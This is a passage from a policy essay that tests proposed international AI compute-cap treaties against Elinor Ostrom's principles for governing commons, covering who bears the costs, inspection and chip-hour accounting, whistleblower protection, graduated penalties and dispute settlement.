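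The two kinds of limit also fail in different ways when research continues. Developers under a FLOP cap use each new method at once, so capability rises gradually, whereas under a capability limit the new methods accumulate unused. Larsen and colleagues warn that a company that broke such a limit, or a thief who stole the methods, could then advance suddenly. They support Pachocki's proposal anyway, because it would delay dangerous systems and give the industry a standard to improve, but they would support it more strongly if it also restricted research. An agency that limited capability instead of compute would therefore still face the hardest question in the MIRI draft.

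A workable agency would probably need both FLOP counts and model tests. It could use FLOP to decide in advance which runs to examine, and tests during and after training to check whether the threshold still makes sense. The MIRI draft already provides for testing supervised models for this purpose. These tests would let the agency observe changing conditions somewhat as herders observe the grass, provided it tested models trained with the best current methods.

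### Who gives up what

Spanish irrigators who receive more water do more of the work on the canals. A compute cap would not match burdens to benefits in this way. The companies at the frontier, their investors and many of their researchers would lose most. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would surrender America's technological lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and forgo useful AI. If the danger is real, the main benefit is survival, which everyone gets whether or not they own chips.

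If the losses from a cap were divided among countries by their share of recently installed AI compute, and the benefits by population, the United States would bear 72 per cent of the losses and receive about 4 per cent of the benefits. India would be in the opposite position, with about 18 per cent of the benefits and a small share of the losses. This calculation exaggerates the American loss, because owners could still use their chips to run existing models. It also counts forgone systems as pure loss. A government sceptical of the danger would see only losses from the cap, but one that expected those systems to kill its citizens would be glad to give them up.

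The cap would also burden some companies more than others. A limit in FLOP is easiest on developers that get the most from each operation, and Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. Developers far below the cap would give up nothing at first and gain ground on the leaders. A Chinese company a few months behind might find that attractive, which could help bring China into an agreement but make it harder to win support in Washington.

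The drafts offer little in return. A single sentence in Miotti's treaty commits governments to work in good faith on distributing the benefits of safe AI worldwide, without specifying amounts, deadlines or an institution. Under the more concrete MIRI draft, members would get access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and only they could own or operate the chips that need supervision. Exemptions for medicine and self-driving vehicles would preserve some of the benefits people hope for. Christoph's permits would raise money, part of which could pay for auditors in poorer countries, but the companies that had to buy the permits would be those already giving up the most.

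Only the draft by Scher and colleagues mentions compensating those who lose out. They suggest that the American government could move chips into monitored centres using eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use if it pays the owner. Payment for the chips would not cover the profits their owners had expected from larger models.

Compensating those who lose most from a rule has usually been easier in environmental treaties than it would be under a compute cap. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries pay into a fund that helps poorer ones meet the cost of giving up ozone-destroying chemicals. Those payments were also fair, because the richer countries had caused most of the damage. Under a compute cap, the largest losers would include companies such as Google, and compensating them would mean that countries such as India and Nigeria paid them. No government would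 propose that, so the largest losers would have to accept the cap for the sake of safety alone. Whether they did would depend on how dangerous they thought uncapped AI was.

Poorer countries would have a different complaint. They would give up little today but might lose the chance to build advanced AI later, and they would depend on the Council for access to the AI that was still permitted. That access is the most valuable thing the MIRI draft offers them and also the least secure, because members could do less with the chips they had been promised each time better methods forced the Council to lower a threshold.

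## Who monitors, and to whom they answer

Lowering a threshold works only if somebody checks that developers comply. Ostrom's fourth principle is that the monitors should be the users themselves or people accountable to them. Cox and colleagues found it to be one of the best-supported principles in their review.

### Guards the farmers could dismiss

In Törbel, nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed in winter. A village official fined anyone who exceeded this quota and kept half the money (Ostrom 1990). Counting the cows took almost no extra work. Herdsmen looked after all of them together on the mountain, and somebody had to count them on arrival anyway to divide the summer's cheese, since each family got its full share only if all the cows it sent were counted.

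Valencia's canals needed more watching, since stealing water in a dry season could save a farmer's whole crop. The farmers on each canal elected a chief official, the syndic, who had to own and farm land there. They also paid guards, called ditch-riders, to patrol the canal for the syndic. A syndic who let the guards share out water unfairly could lose the job. Farmers whose turn was coming worked in the fields nearest the canal so as not to miss the water, and from there they also kept watch on the neighbour ahead and the ditch-riders.

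Taking turns with the water let farmers monitor each other with little effort. A farmer finishing a turn would have liked a few more minutes of water, and the next farmer would have liked to start early, but each stopped the other from cheating just by being there. The guards might still catch anything the farmers missed, and vice versa.

Books of fines survive from 1443 and 1486 for Castellón, an irrigated area with institutions much like Valencia's. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers brought the rest, and whoever made the accusation received a third of the fine. Around 200 cases a year involved taking water illegally. Ostrom estimated that some 1,000 irrigators each had about 25 chances a year to steal water, so the recorded rate of theft was:

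200 ÷ (1,000 × 25) = 0.8 per cent

The guards must have missed some thefts, but even if the true rate was four times the recorded one, farmers resisted the temptation about 97 times in 100. An irrigation system can tolerate that much theft, but a compute cap probably can't tolerate a similar rate of violations. Even at the recorded Castellón rate, 1,000 data centres with one chance each a year to break the cap would produce eight violations a year.

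The Japanese village of Shiwa faced a problem closer to that of a compute cap. During a severe drought, one broken dike could do great harm, and the guards were as tempted to break the dikes as everyone else. So all the adult men patrolled every night and watched each other until the emergency was over. Supporters of a compute cap want this kind of vigilance to last for decades.

Ostrom also thought that shared norms lower the cost of monitoring. Where people expect each other to cheat at every opportunity, they need expensive monitoring, which is worth paying for only if cooperation brings large benefits. The United States and China would start with roughly that level of distrust.

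### Two inspectors in one data centre

Scher and colleagues try to make monitoring easier by gathering the chips into declared sites, much as Törbel's villagers could count their cows because the whole herd went up the mountain. Each site might have to be within 12 hours' travel of an international airport. If a country had too many sites to watch, the Technical Body could make it combine them. Each site would be monitored continuously through inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of electricity and network traffic. If these methods could not show what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

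The Swiss village of Törbel counted each family's cows to divide up the cheese, and the count also showed who was grazing too many. Cloud billing records could serve a similar purpose. Cloud companies record how much computing each customer uses so that they can charge for it, and customers complain if the bill is too high. An agency could compare these records with what developers declare. But this check is missing when a company such as Google trains a model on its own chips, because the seller and the customer are the same.

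The American and Chinese inspectors who must both approve a supervised training run resemble two irrigators at a canal gate. At a data centre in Texas, the American inspector might be tempted to overlook something, but the Chinese inspector would have a strong reason to look closely. In China their roles would be reversed, so each government would need to trust only its own inspector.

A Valencian irrigator who suspected a neighbour could complain to the water court but had no right to shut the neighbour's gate. The inspectors, however, can stop a training run, so a government that wants to hold back a rival company only has to tell its inspector not to sign. When the company is South Korean, both governments may have that motive. It would be safer for inspectors only to report what they find and for the Technical Body to decide by a fixed deadline whether the run may go ahead, although either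 government could still veto its decision.

Governments already station inspectors in private businesses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at every commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate unless a government inspector is on site. Foreign inspectors are harder to accept. The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet missiles of intermediate range, let each side watch the gates of designated former missile factories for up to thirteen years. Inspectors could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any departing vehicle big enough to carry a missile, but they could not go inside the factory. Watching a data centre from outside would prove much less, because a training run happens entirely indoors, while a missile has to leave through the gate.

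### Blocking an inspection at home

Continuous monitoring covers only the sites that governments have declared. If a member suspects that another country has a secret site, it can request a challenge inspection. Once the Executive Council approves the request, the suspected country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, members' officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the requesting country and the inspected country must accept the inspectors on the team, and no country has to allow more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

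Twenty inspections are enough to test suspicions, but inspectors would need somebody to tell them where to look. If a country had 1,000 buildings that might contain a hidden cluster, and one of them did, 20 random visits would have only a 2 per cent chance of including it.

A more serious weakness is that each Council member could veto an inspection of its own territory. South Korea could object to particular inspectors but would have no vote on whether an inspection took place.

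Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention's voting rule is almost the reverse of theirs. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Similarly, in Valencia's water court, a canal's syndic does not help judge disputes concerning that canal.

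In a council of two, the same rule would leave the accuser to decide alone. That may be acceptable, because the limit of 20 inspections a year would restrain a government that wanted to harass its rival, and the rival could respond with inspections of its own. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, gave each side the right to conduct up to 18 inspections a year without anyone else's approval. Those inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, so even an unconditional right to inspect depends on the other side letting inspectors in.

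A veto would at least tell the accuser something. Suppose China thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a suspicious American site is breaking the cap, and that a guilty government would always veto an inspection. If an innocent government would also veto half the time, to protect military secrets, the probability of guilt after a veto is:

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 18 per cent

If an innocent government would veto only one time in ten, the probability that a vetoing government is guilty rises to 53 per cent. A veto is therefore strong evidence of guilt only when innocent governments have little to fear from inspectors. The draft tells inspectors to pass on only information relevant to the agreement, but a government that doubted they would obey would still have an innocent reason to veto.

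Scher and colleagues expect Washington and Beijing to rely on their own intelligence services as well as the Technical Body, which would have to give both governments everything it learned, unfiltered. Members would also promise not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately conceal things from them. This partly makes up for the veto, because if Washington used it to block an inspection, Beijing could still study satellite images and talk to informants.

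Intelligence services can also report violations that don't exist. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that UN inspectors had not found and that turned out not to exist. The MIRI draft allows force as a last resort, so a government that is complying might one day need inspectors to confirm it, and by vetoing an inspection it would lose its best evidence.

### What nuclear and chemical inspectors have found

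The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is good at watching nuclear sites it knows about. Scher and colleagues report that it monitors more than 700 facilities with over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation detectors and other sensors, and 23,000 seals.

The IAEA has had more trouble with secret programmes. Before the Gulf War of 1991, its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites but missed a large weapons programme, part of it at a site they were visiting. In response, the agency in 1997 drew up a further agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared material. By June 2025, 144 states had accepted such visits.

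In 1993, after other governments supplied intelligence about undeclared plutonium in North Korea, the IAEA demanded a special inspection. North Korea had no veto over the demand, but it refused to let the inspectors in and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a bomb in 2006. Monitoring did not fail in this case, since the warning came thirteen years before the test.

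Chemical weapons inspectors have a similar record. By the summer of 2023, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stockpiles they declared on joining, while the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitored the work. Syria, one of those members, gave up its declared stockpile within about a year of renouncing chemical weapons in 2013. Yet the OPCW later blamed the Syrian government for two attacks with the nerve agent sarin in 2017, as al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) recounts. Syria had either kept some sarin or made more.

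Inspectors made more progress after the Syrian government fell in December 2024 and the new authorities helped them. Poor security still forced them to postpone a visit to one military base in 2025, and they reached it only in late January 2026 (OPCW, 2026). AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that a search that May, also with Syrian help, found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. For more than a decade, inspectors had dealt with a member that declared a stockpile and let them watch its destruction while keeping other weapons hidden.

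Throughout that time, other members could have demanded a challenge inspection. No government has publicly requested one since the convention took effect in 1997. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018, after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma. Instead, they launched airstrikes a week later, and the article questions their choice of one of the targets. Inspectors could have tested the intelligence about that site before the strikes.

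Governments have reasons not to request an inspection. The accuser has to reveal some of its evidence, which may expose a spy, and if inspectors find nothing, the accused will appear innocent. The threat of an inspection may still deter cheating, but nobody can tell how much because no government has used the procedure.

A government that accuses another under the MIRI draft would face the same consequences, and the inspection might then be vetoed, so challenge inspections could be just as rare. Regular short-notice visits, like those under New START, would be easier to request because a government would not have to accuse anybody. Some of the 20 inspections a year could be of this type.

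### What inspectors could check today

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that inspectors could already go into data centres, count the chips and install cameras, but that most of the more technical methods need years of research. It recommends tracking chips through the supply chain as more reliable than searching for secret data centres.

Koopmanschap and Barten also consider the search for undeclared data centres the weakest part of enforcement. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, because the cooling equipment is easy to see, but they are much less reliable for smaller sites. This estimate comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

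Satellites can reliably spot facilities with about 10,000 H100s or more, roughly 600 times the MIRI draft's registration threshold of 16. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day. An agency would also need sales records, electricity data and informants, most of which are easier to obtain with the help of the country's own government. Epoch AI, using public sources and looking only for large facilities, has located sites containing about 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips.

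Inside a declared data centre, inspectors have to establish what the chips are doing. One method is a kind of bookkeeping. The operator records every job, and the inspectors check that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. An H100 working at 40 per cent of full speed performs about 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a run at the cap needs:

10²⁴ ÷ (1.44 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 694,000 chip-hours

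A hall with 1,000 H100s can supply 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can verify 90 per cent of them, the other 72,000 amount to about a tenth of a forbidden run. The inspectors would have to keep a running total, since unverified hours add up from month to month.

It is much harder to show that nobody has carried out an unreported run of 10²² FLOP, the size at which supervision starts. Such a run takes only about 7,000 chip-hours, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent of the chip-hours in a month. Bookkeeping can therefore help enforce the ban more easily than the rule that developers must report smaller runs.

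The records also have to be true. Inspectors could choose jobs at random, run them again and compare the results. If 5 per cent of the entries were false, a sample of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one of them. Finding somewhere to rerun the jobs is difficult, because an American company would not want its code on a Chinese computer, and the Chinese government would not trust the results from an American one. They would need a data centre that both sides trusted, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order".

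Inspectors could avoid looking at code by limiting the connections between chips. With current methods, chips training a large model have to exchange far more data than chips running a finished one. If small groups of chips had only slow links to the outside, a data centre could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently train a large model. This would need only minor changes to existing equipment, though inspectors would still have to visit. It would work less well if researchers found ways to train with less communication, and the MIRI draft restricts such research.

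Other engineers are designing secure processors that would sit beside each AI chip and check its work without revealing secrets. In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that one version could be ready within two years and then added to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on governance hardware built into chips and considered two to five more years the most relevant estimate.

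Few people are working on these problems. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, TIME, August 2026) describes a small group of engineers developing technology that could make a slowdown possible. If governments signed a treaty before such tools were ready, they would have to rely mainly on inspectors inside data centres, the arrangement that most worries anyone with secrets to protect.

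### Workers who speak up

A secret project needs staff, and some of them may share the concerns that led to the cap. The MIRI draft would protect employees, officials, suppliers and others who report violations in good faith, along with their families. Companies could not enforce confidentiality agreements against them, member states would offer them asylum, and retaliation would violate the international agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective, and they need no new technology.

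The more workers a project has, the more likely it is that at least one will report a violation. If each worker independently has a 1 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one report is about 18 per cent with 20 workers and 87 per cent with 200 (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). These figures are only a rough guide, because real workers influence each other and a government could choose loyal ones.

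Monitoring depends heavily on whether workers can report violations safely. Scher and colleagues point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not protect informants from retaliation by their governments. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who told a British newspaper about Israel's nuclear weapons in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. Israel had not joined the treaty, but a member of a compute agreement that was hiding a forbidden training run would also have little reason to respect a whistleblower clause. Asylum is more useful because it depends on a different government keeping its word.

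Castellón also paid its accusers. The MIRI draft includes no such payments; Scher and colleagues considered them but worried that they would look like bribing people to betray their countries. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects in large cases. Rewards can encourage false or spiteful reports. In 1486 one farmer in Castellón accused others of theft five times and faced thirteen accusations himself, mostly as part of a feud between two families. But such feuds were very rare, even though Castellón had rewarded accusers for decades. An agency could reduce the risk by paying only for reports that inspectors had confirmed.

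### Paid by the states it watches

The monitoring arrangement in the MIRI draft can look like Valencia's on a larger scale. The United States and China would pay for the Technical Body and choose its Director-General, whom they could recall. The two countries also have most of the world's AI chips, so the monitors would answer to the largest users, as Ostrom's fourth principle requires.

In Valencia, however, a farmer who stole water mostly hurt other farmers on the same canal, who also paid the guards, whereas a forbidden training run would endanger people with no say over the monitors. Stern wanted global monitors to be independent of the main users, but warned that this is hard to achieve when the monitors depend on those users for money or essential information. The Technical Body would depend on the United States and China for both.

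If the two countries shared the cost equally, either could withhold half the agency's income, and either could veto an increase. The governments that the IAEA inspects also help fund it, but about 180 members share its costs, and the largest contributor, the United States, pays roughly a quarter. A levy on new chips would make the AI agency less dependent on the two governments. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, so a 1 per cent levy on a million of them would raise about $310 million.

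Dependence on the United States and China for information would be harder to reduce, because the Technical Body would have inspectors but no satellites or spies. Scher and colleagues thought that giving it a full intelligence service would be unprecedented, and unnecessary because governments already have strong reasons to watch for superintelligence. That argument is convincing for the United States and China, since each would want to catch the other cheating, but less so for countries that have to take their word.

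Rivalry also protects outsiders only while the rivals disagree. If Washington and Beijing each wanted an exception for their armed forces, they could agree not to inspect each other's military data centres too closely. The draft already allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. India could ask for a challenge inspection, but both powers would have to approve it. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the available technology but leave open who would run the controls, which better cameras would not settle.

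Even the later, looser wording of Ostrom's principle requires monitors to be at least partly accountable to users. The MIRI draft would meet that requirement only for the United States and China, not for most other countries with AI chips. It would also fail Stern's test, which counts everyone at risk.

Murcia's irrigators shared this kind of power among about 30 canals by drawing lots. Every year they put the names of the canals' officials into two bowls, and every month they drew seven to serve as the water court. The agency could fill some places on each inspection team by drawing lots among qualified inspectors from all the other members. A Brazilian inspector in a Texan data centre would have no American or Chinese company to protect, and could tell the other members whether the official report matched what the team had seen.

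## Penalties and disputes when one breach could be irreversible

Ostrom's fifth principle calls for penalties that start small, and her sixth calls for quick, cheap ways to settle disputes. Both depend on the community surviving the first offence, and supporters of a compute cap doubt that it would.

### A few pennies for stolen water

The irrigators of Castellón recorded 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. About 42 per cent were for taking water illegally, and the rest were for harming others, for example by flooding a road or wasting water. The rules allowed heavy fines, but Ostrom reports that offenders paid a few pennies at most. The amount varied with the gravity of the offence, the state of the economy and probably what the offender could afford. Even so, the recorded rate of theft was only 0.8 per cent, and two-thirds of the people fined in a year never appeared in the records again.

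Ostrom explains that a farmer whose crop was dying might be ruined by waiting for the next turn, and that a harsh fine would have made an otherwise reliable neighbour resent the rules. The fine was also only part of the penalty, because other farmers learned who had cheated. About a third of the irrigators met a guard in a typical year, so everyone knew that the patrols were real.

To explain why the others kept complying, Ostrom borrowed the idea of "quasi-voluntary compliance" from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who used it to describe taxpayers. Most people pay without anyone forcing them, but the state can force the evaders it catches. Taxpayers go on paying as long as they believe that the government will keep its side of the bargain and that other people are paying too. Levi expected a ruler to enforce the rules, whereas Ostrom's irrigators enforced their own. A small fine showed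 the thief that somebody was watching and reassured the others that the rule was still enforced.

Governments could comply with a compute cap for the same reason. If inspectors caught an American company filing a false report and the US government corrected it, the Chinese government might have more confidence in the inspectors. But it would not be reassured to learn that the company had already trained a superintelligence.

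### How a small fine can be enough

Whether a small fine deters cheating depends on what else the cheat stands to lose. Let *G* be the gain from breaking a rule, *p* the chance of detection, *F* the fine and *v* the yearly value of continued cooperation. The discount factor *δ* is what a benefit next year is worth compared with the same benefit now. If the others stop cooperating with anyone they catch, a user complies when:

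*G* < *p*(*F* + *δv*/(1 − *δ*))

The last term adds up the value of cooperation in all future years. Suppose *v* is 10 and *δ* is 0.9. Next year's cooperation is then worth 9 today, the following year's is worth 8.1, and all future years together are worth 90. With a fine of 1 and an 80 per cent chance of detection, a user who cheats can expect to lose 0.8 × 91, or 72.8. That is well above a gain of 20 from cheating, so the user complies. If the chance of detection is only 20 per cent, the expected loss falls to 18.2 and the user cheats.

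The fine hardly matters when monitoring is good, since abolishing it would lower the expected loss only from 72.8 to 72. When detection is at 20 per cent, the fine would have to exceed 10 to restore compliance. An impatient user, with *δ* at 0.5, values the future at only 10, so even an 80 per cent chance of detection produces an expected loss of just 8.8. A government that expected the AI race to be over in a few years would behave like this user.

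Ostrom's irrigators did not cut off a neighbour for one theft, so the formula overstates what an offender lost after a first offence. If the offender loses only a share of future cooperation, for instance through a damaged reputation, that share must exceed about 27 per cent to deter a gain of 20 at the higher rate of detection. A community can therefore keep the fine light, but a complete pardon would encourage more theft.

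Game theorists have often assumed the harshest response, a "grim trigger", in which one violation ends cooperation for ever. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) points out that a single false alarm can then destroy the arrangement. If inspectors had a 5 per cent chance each year of wrongly reporting a violation, the chance of at least one false report in 20 years would be 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). Penalties that rise with each violation let members recover from a mistake, which is valuable in an agreement that might have to last for decades.

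### What researchers have found about mild first penalties

The best field evidence comes from Mula, another irrigated town in south-eastern Spain. *Water Theft As Social Insurance* (Donna and Espín-Sánchez, 2024) draws on the records of every trial in the town's water court between 1851 and 1948. There were 282 trials and 175 convictions among roughly 500 farmers, a theft rate about a hundredth of Castellón's. Judges could impose fines of up to 25 pesetas, a week's wage, but the average was about 5, a day's wage. Offenders also paid for the water. In one 1906 case, the court fined first offenders two pesetas each and warned them that a second offence would bring a larger fine.

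Donna and Espín-Sánchez argue that this leniency was a form of insurance. A poor farmer who could not buy water in a bad year could steal some to save the fruit trees and pay a small fine. But the fine was small only the first time. A farmer who stole without needing to would face a harsher penalty for stealing again in a real emergency, so losing a clean record was itself a heavy punishment.

Mula's judges punished repeat offenders more severely, but there were only seven such cases in 97 years. Flooded fields were also easy to spot, so thieves were likely to be caught. But Donna and Espín-Sánchez note that some people in Castellón offended several times in the same year, yet none received a large punishment. Ostrom's best-documented fines varied with the circumstances but apparently did not rise with repeat offenses.

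Older records raise more doubts. *Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021) examined the rules of 24 long-lived commons in the Netherlands, Spain and England. Fewer than half of the Dutch and Spanish rules carried any penalty, compared with 79 per cent of the English ones, which came from manor courts where the users had less control. Penalties that rose with repetition were rare, at about 7 per cent in the Netherlands, 1 per cent in Spain and none in England, but they could rise steeply. In the Dutch town of Coevorden in 1617, an owner who put unbranded animals on the common paid one daalder for the first offence and another for the second, and lost the animals on the third.

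De Moor and colleagues conclude that graduated sanctions mattered less than Ostrom suggested. They have good evidence that communities seldom wrote such penalties down, but it can't show how well the penalties worked, because they selected only commons that had lasted. Informal penalties also left no trace in the archives. Cox and colleagues also included commons that had failed, and found that communities with graduated sanctions succeeded more often.

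In the Dutch findings, rules about peat and other resources that do not grow back were more likely to carry a penalty than rules about grass or wood, though this was not true in England. If each dangerous training run permanently uses up some margin of safety, that margin is more like peat than like grass or wood.

The evidence is mixed on whether graduated penalties work better than strict ones. *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024) reports a laboratory game about a shared resource in which graduated penalties worked better in the long term. *Strict or Graduated Punishment?* (Shimao and Nakamaru, 2013) describes a computer simulation in which strict punishment worked better when the population had a spatial structure. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public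 Goods Games* (Alsobaya, 2025) reports that punishment consistently made people contribute more to the group, but its effect on what they took home ranged from a 43 per cent gain to a 44 per cent loss.

*If Cooperation Is Likely Punish Mildly* (Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki, 2013) may contain the most useful result for a treaty. It uses the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift and each would rather the other did the shovelling. Severe punishment showed an advantage only when people were very unlikely to cooperate without it. By that reasoning, mild penalties could be enough between two governments that both feared superintelligence, while a government that saw no danger would have to be threatened with severe ones.

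### When a successful breach ends the game

In all these studies, the community survives the offence and can punish the offender later. Suppose instead that a developer who completes a forbidden run gains *W* and can never be punished, because the new system puts its owner beyond anyone's reach. A fine is then possible only if inspectors stop the run in time, with probability *r*. A run they stop earns nothing, and cooperation ends in either case. The developer complies when:

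(1 − *r*)*W* < *rF* + *δv*/(1 − *δ*)

If the future value stays at 90 and the fine at 1, and *W* is 1,000, inspectors must stop more than 91 per cent of forbidden runs. Discovering a run a year afterwards deters nobody. In the earlier example, with a gain of 20, it was enough to catch 22 per cent of cheats at any time. A fine of 1,000 would halve the requirement to about 46 per cent, so heavy penalties are useful here in a way they were not in Castellón.

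Deterrence depends on the developer's own estimate of *W*. A developer who expects a superintelligence to kill its makers already has no reason to build one, so the agency has to deter the most optimistic developer, who may also be the most confident of escaping punishment.

Deterrence would have to succeed every time, so even a violation rate as low as Mula's would be too high. Ostrom wrote that "100% compliance is essential" where one violation can do enormous harm and the temptation is great. Her example was Shiwa, where nightly patrols prevented anyone from breaking a dike. A compute agency would likewise need the power to switch off chips before anyone had determined who was to blame.

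### From a query to an air strike

Two articles of the MIRI draft deal with violations. Under Article XI, a government that suspects another of cheating notifies that government, the Director-General and the Executive Council. The accused government must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that does not resolve the matter, the Council can investigate and choose from a list of responses to any violation it finds. Article XII covers "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and military attack.

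| Response | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Extra monitoring, or limits on AI work | The Council, by consensus |
| Surrender of AI hardware | The Council, by consensus |
| A call for sanctions | The Council, by consensus, with governments imposing them |
| Trade, financial or visa restrictions | Any government, on its own |
| Sabotage, seizure or attack | Any government with credible evidence, with a Council review afterwards |

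The responses become more severe down the table, but they are not graduated in Ostrom's sense, because Article XI does not match responses to types of offence, require the Council to begin with the mildest, or take account of earlier violations. The clearest step is between peaceful measures and force. Except in emergencies, Article XII makes force a last resort, after measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Since Scher and colleagues think a single forbidden system could be fatal, governments could treat almost any serious suspicion as an emergency.

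Article XII limits when and how members may attack. The evidence must concern an attempt to build superintelligence, so a late report alone would not justify bombing a data centre. A government that attacks must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not annex territory or overthrow the other government. The remaining members promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression. Scher and colleagues made these terms explicit because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences. But a nuclear power whose data centre had just been bombed seems very unlikely to feel bound by the promise not to treat the attack as aggression.

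Force also has to be used before training ends. A finished model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes in a common format, which fits on a portable drive. An attack during training could stop the project, but a week after training ends, somebody might already have taken the model out of the building.

### Separating late reports from hidden runs

A graduated scale of penalties must distinguish minor breaches from grave ones. The MIRI draft relies partly on intent, which is hard to prove because a government hiding a forbidden run would also claim that its paperwork was late. The agency could instead judge a breach by how much computing it left unobserved.

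Whether a late registration is a minor breach depends on the size of the cluster as well as the length of the delay. A run at the cap takes about 694,000 chip-hours on H100s. If a government registers a cluster of 16 H100s a month late, inspectors have missed at most 11,520 chip-hours. This breach is minor because the missed chip-hours are less than 2 per cent of a run at the cap, though they are enough for a run that needs permission. If the cluster has 1,000 H100s, a month is long enough to break the cap.

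An agency could base its penalties on how much chip time an operator can't account for. For a few thousand missing chip-hours, it might issue a warning and check the operator's logs. A second lapse could bring permanent inspectors at the owner's expense. Once the unexplained total passed perhaps a tenth of the compute in the largest permitted training run, the agency would have the chips shut off until someone accounted for the time. The total would have to carry over from year to year, or an operator could cheat indefinitely by staying just under the limit each time. The agency would have to lower these thresholds as better training methods reduced the compute needed for a dangerous system.

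This scale would not cover every breach, since a company could punish a whistleblower or pursue forbidden research without any chip-hours going missing. But it would let the agency treat most clerical failures as Castellón treated a farmer's first theft, without having to guess at motives.

By the same arithmetic, a site with 10,000 H100s could complete a run at the cap in about 69 hours, before the five-day deadline for its government to answer a query. Scher and colleagues chose five days because the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten, and they accept that five may be too long. The delay is more dangerous at a secret site, where the run could continue while the query is pending. At declared sites, the Technical Body can pause a supervised run, and operators must switch off chips that inspectors can't verify.

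### The water court and the Council

The first requirement of Ostrom's sixth principle is that disputes be settled quickly, and Valencia's water court still sets a high standard. An irrigator with a complaint waits a week at most for a decision. The elected heads of the seven canals hear the case in public, with a presiding officer asking the questions, and apply the rules of the canal where the dispute arose. The court keeps costs low by recording only the decision, not the arguments.

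Inexpensive ways to settle disputes matter even when nobody is cheating. Ostrom gives the example of a rule that each irrigator must send one person for one day to clean the canal. Irrigators could disagree about whether a child counts or whether four hours is a day's work. A compute cap would raise similar questions, such as whether a run that crashed and restarted counts once or twice. If members can't get an answer, the honest ones may come to feel foolish for interpreting the rules strictly.

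The MIRI draft sets short deadlines for a first reply but none for the Council's ruling. The larger problem is who would decide the case. MIRI describes the Council as a possible "neutral arbitrator", and it could be one in a dispute between Brazil and India. But in a dispute between the United States and China, the only two judges would be the accuser and the accused. If both stood aside, as the head of a canal does in Valencia, nobody would be left to rule.

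In Murcia's court, the mayor presides and votes only to break a tie. The two superpowers would be unlikely to accept a tie-breaker, but they might accept help establishing the facts. A panel of engineers from other member countries could answer narrow technical questions within two days, such as how many chip-hours were unaccounted for at a site. The governments would still decide on any penalty, but it would be harder for them to base it on an invented account.

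Miotti's treaty has even fewer provisions for enforcement, and no scale of penalties. Miotti leaves disputes to negotiation or any other peaceful means the parties choose, and asks governments to report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council. Negotiation costs little, but a government training a forbidden system has a strong reason to prolong it.

### How the ozone treaty handled Russia

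The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has a gentler procedure that has worked against a great power. A committee of ten countries, two from each of five regions, examines cases of non-compliance. Other members or the treaty's secretariat can bring a case, and a government can report itself. Countries involved in a case take no part in drafting the committee's recommendations, much as in Valencia. The full meeting of members can then offer help, issue a caution, or suspend a country's rights under the treaty, including its trading rights.

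Russia tested the procedure in 1995, when it announced that it would miss the January 1996 deadline for ending production of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals. Its economy was in turmoil after the collapse of the Soviet Union. The members supported international funding for the Russian phase-out but made payment depend on proper reporting, and they restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals despite its objections. Foreign donors later helped pay to close the factories, and Russia stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000.

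This is close to what Ostrom described, but on the scale of states. Russia had admitted the problem, the first response was mostly help, and the country returned to compliance. An AI agency could respond in the same way to a government that finds and reports an unregistered cluster on its own territory. Punishing that government for its report would discourage others from coming forward.

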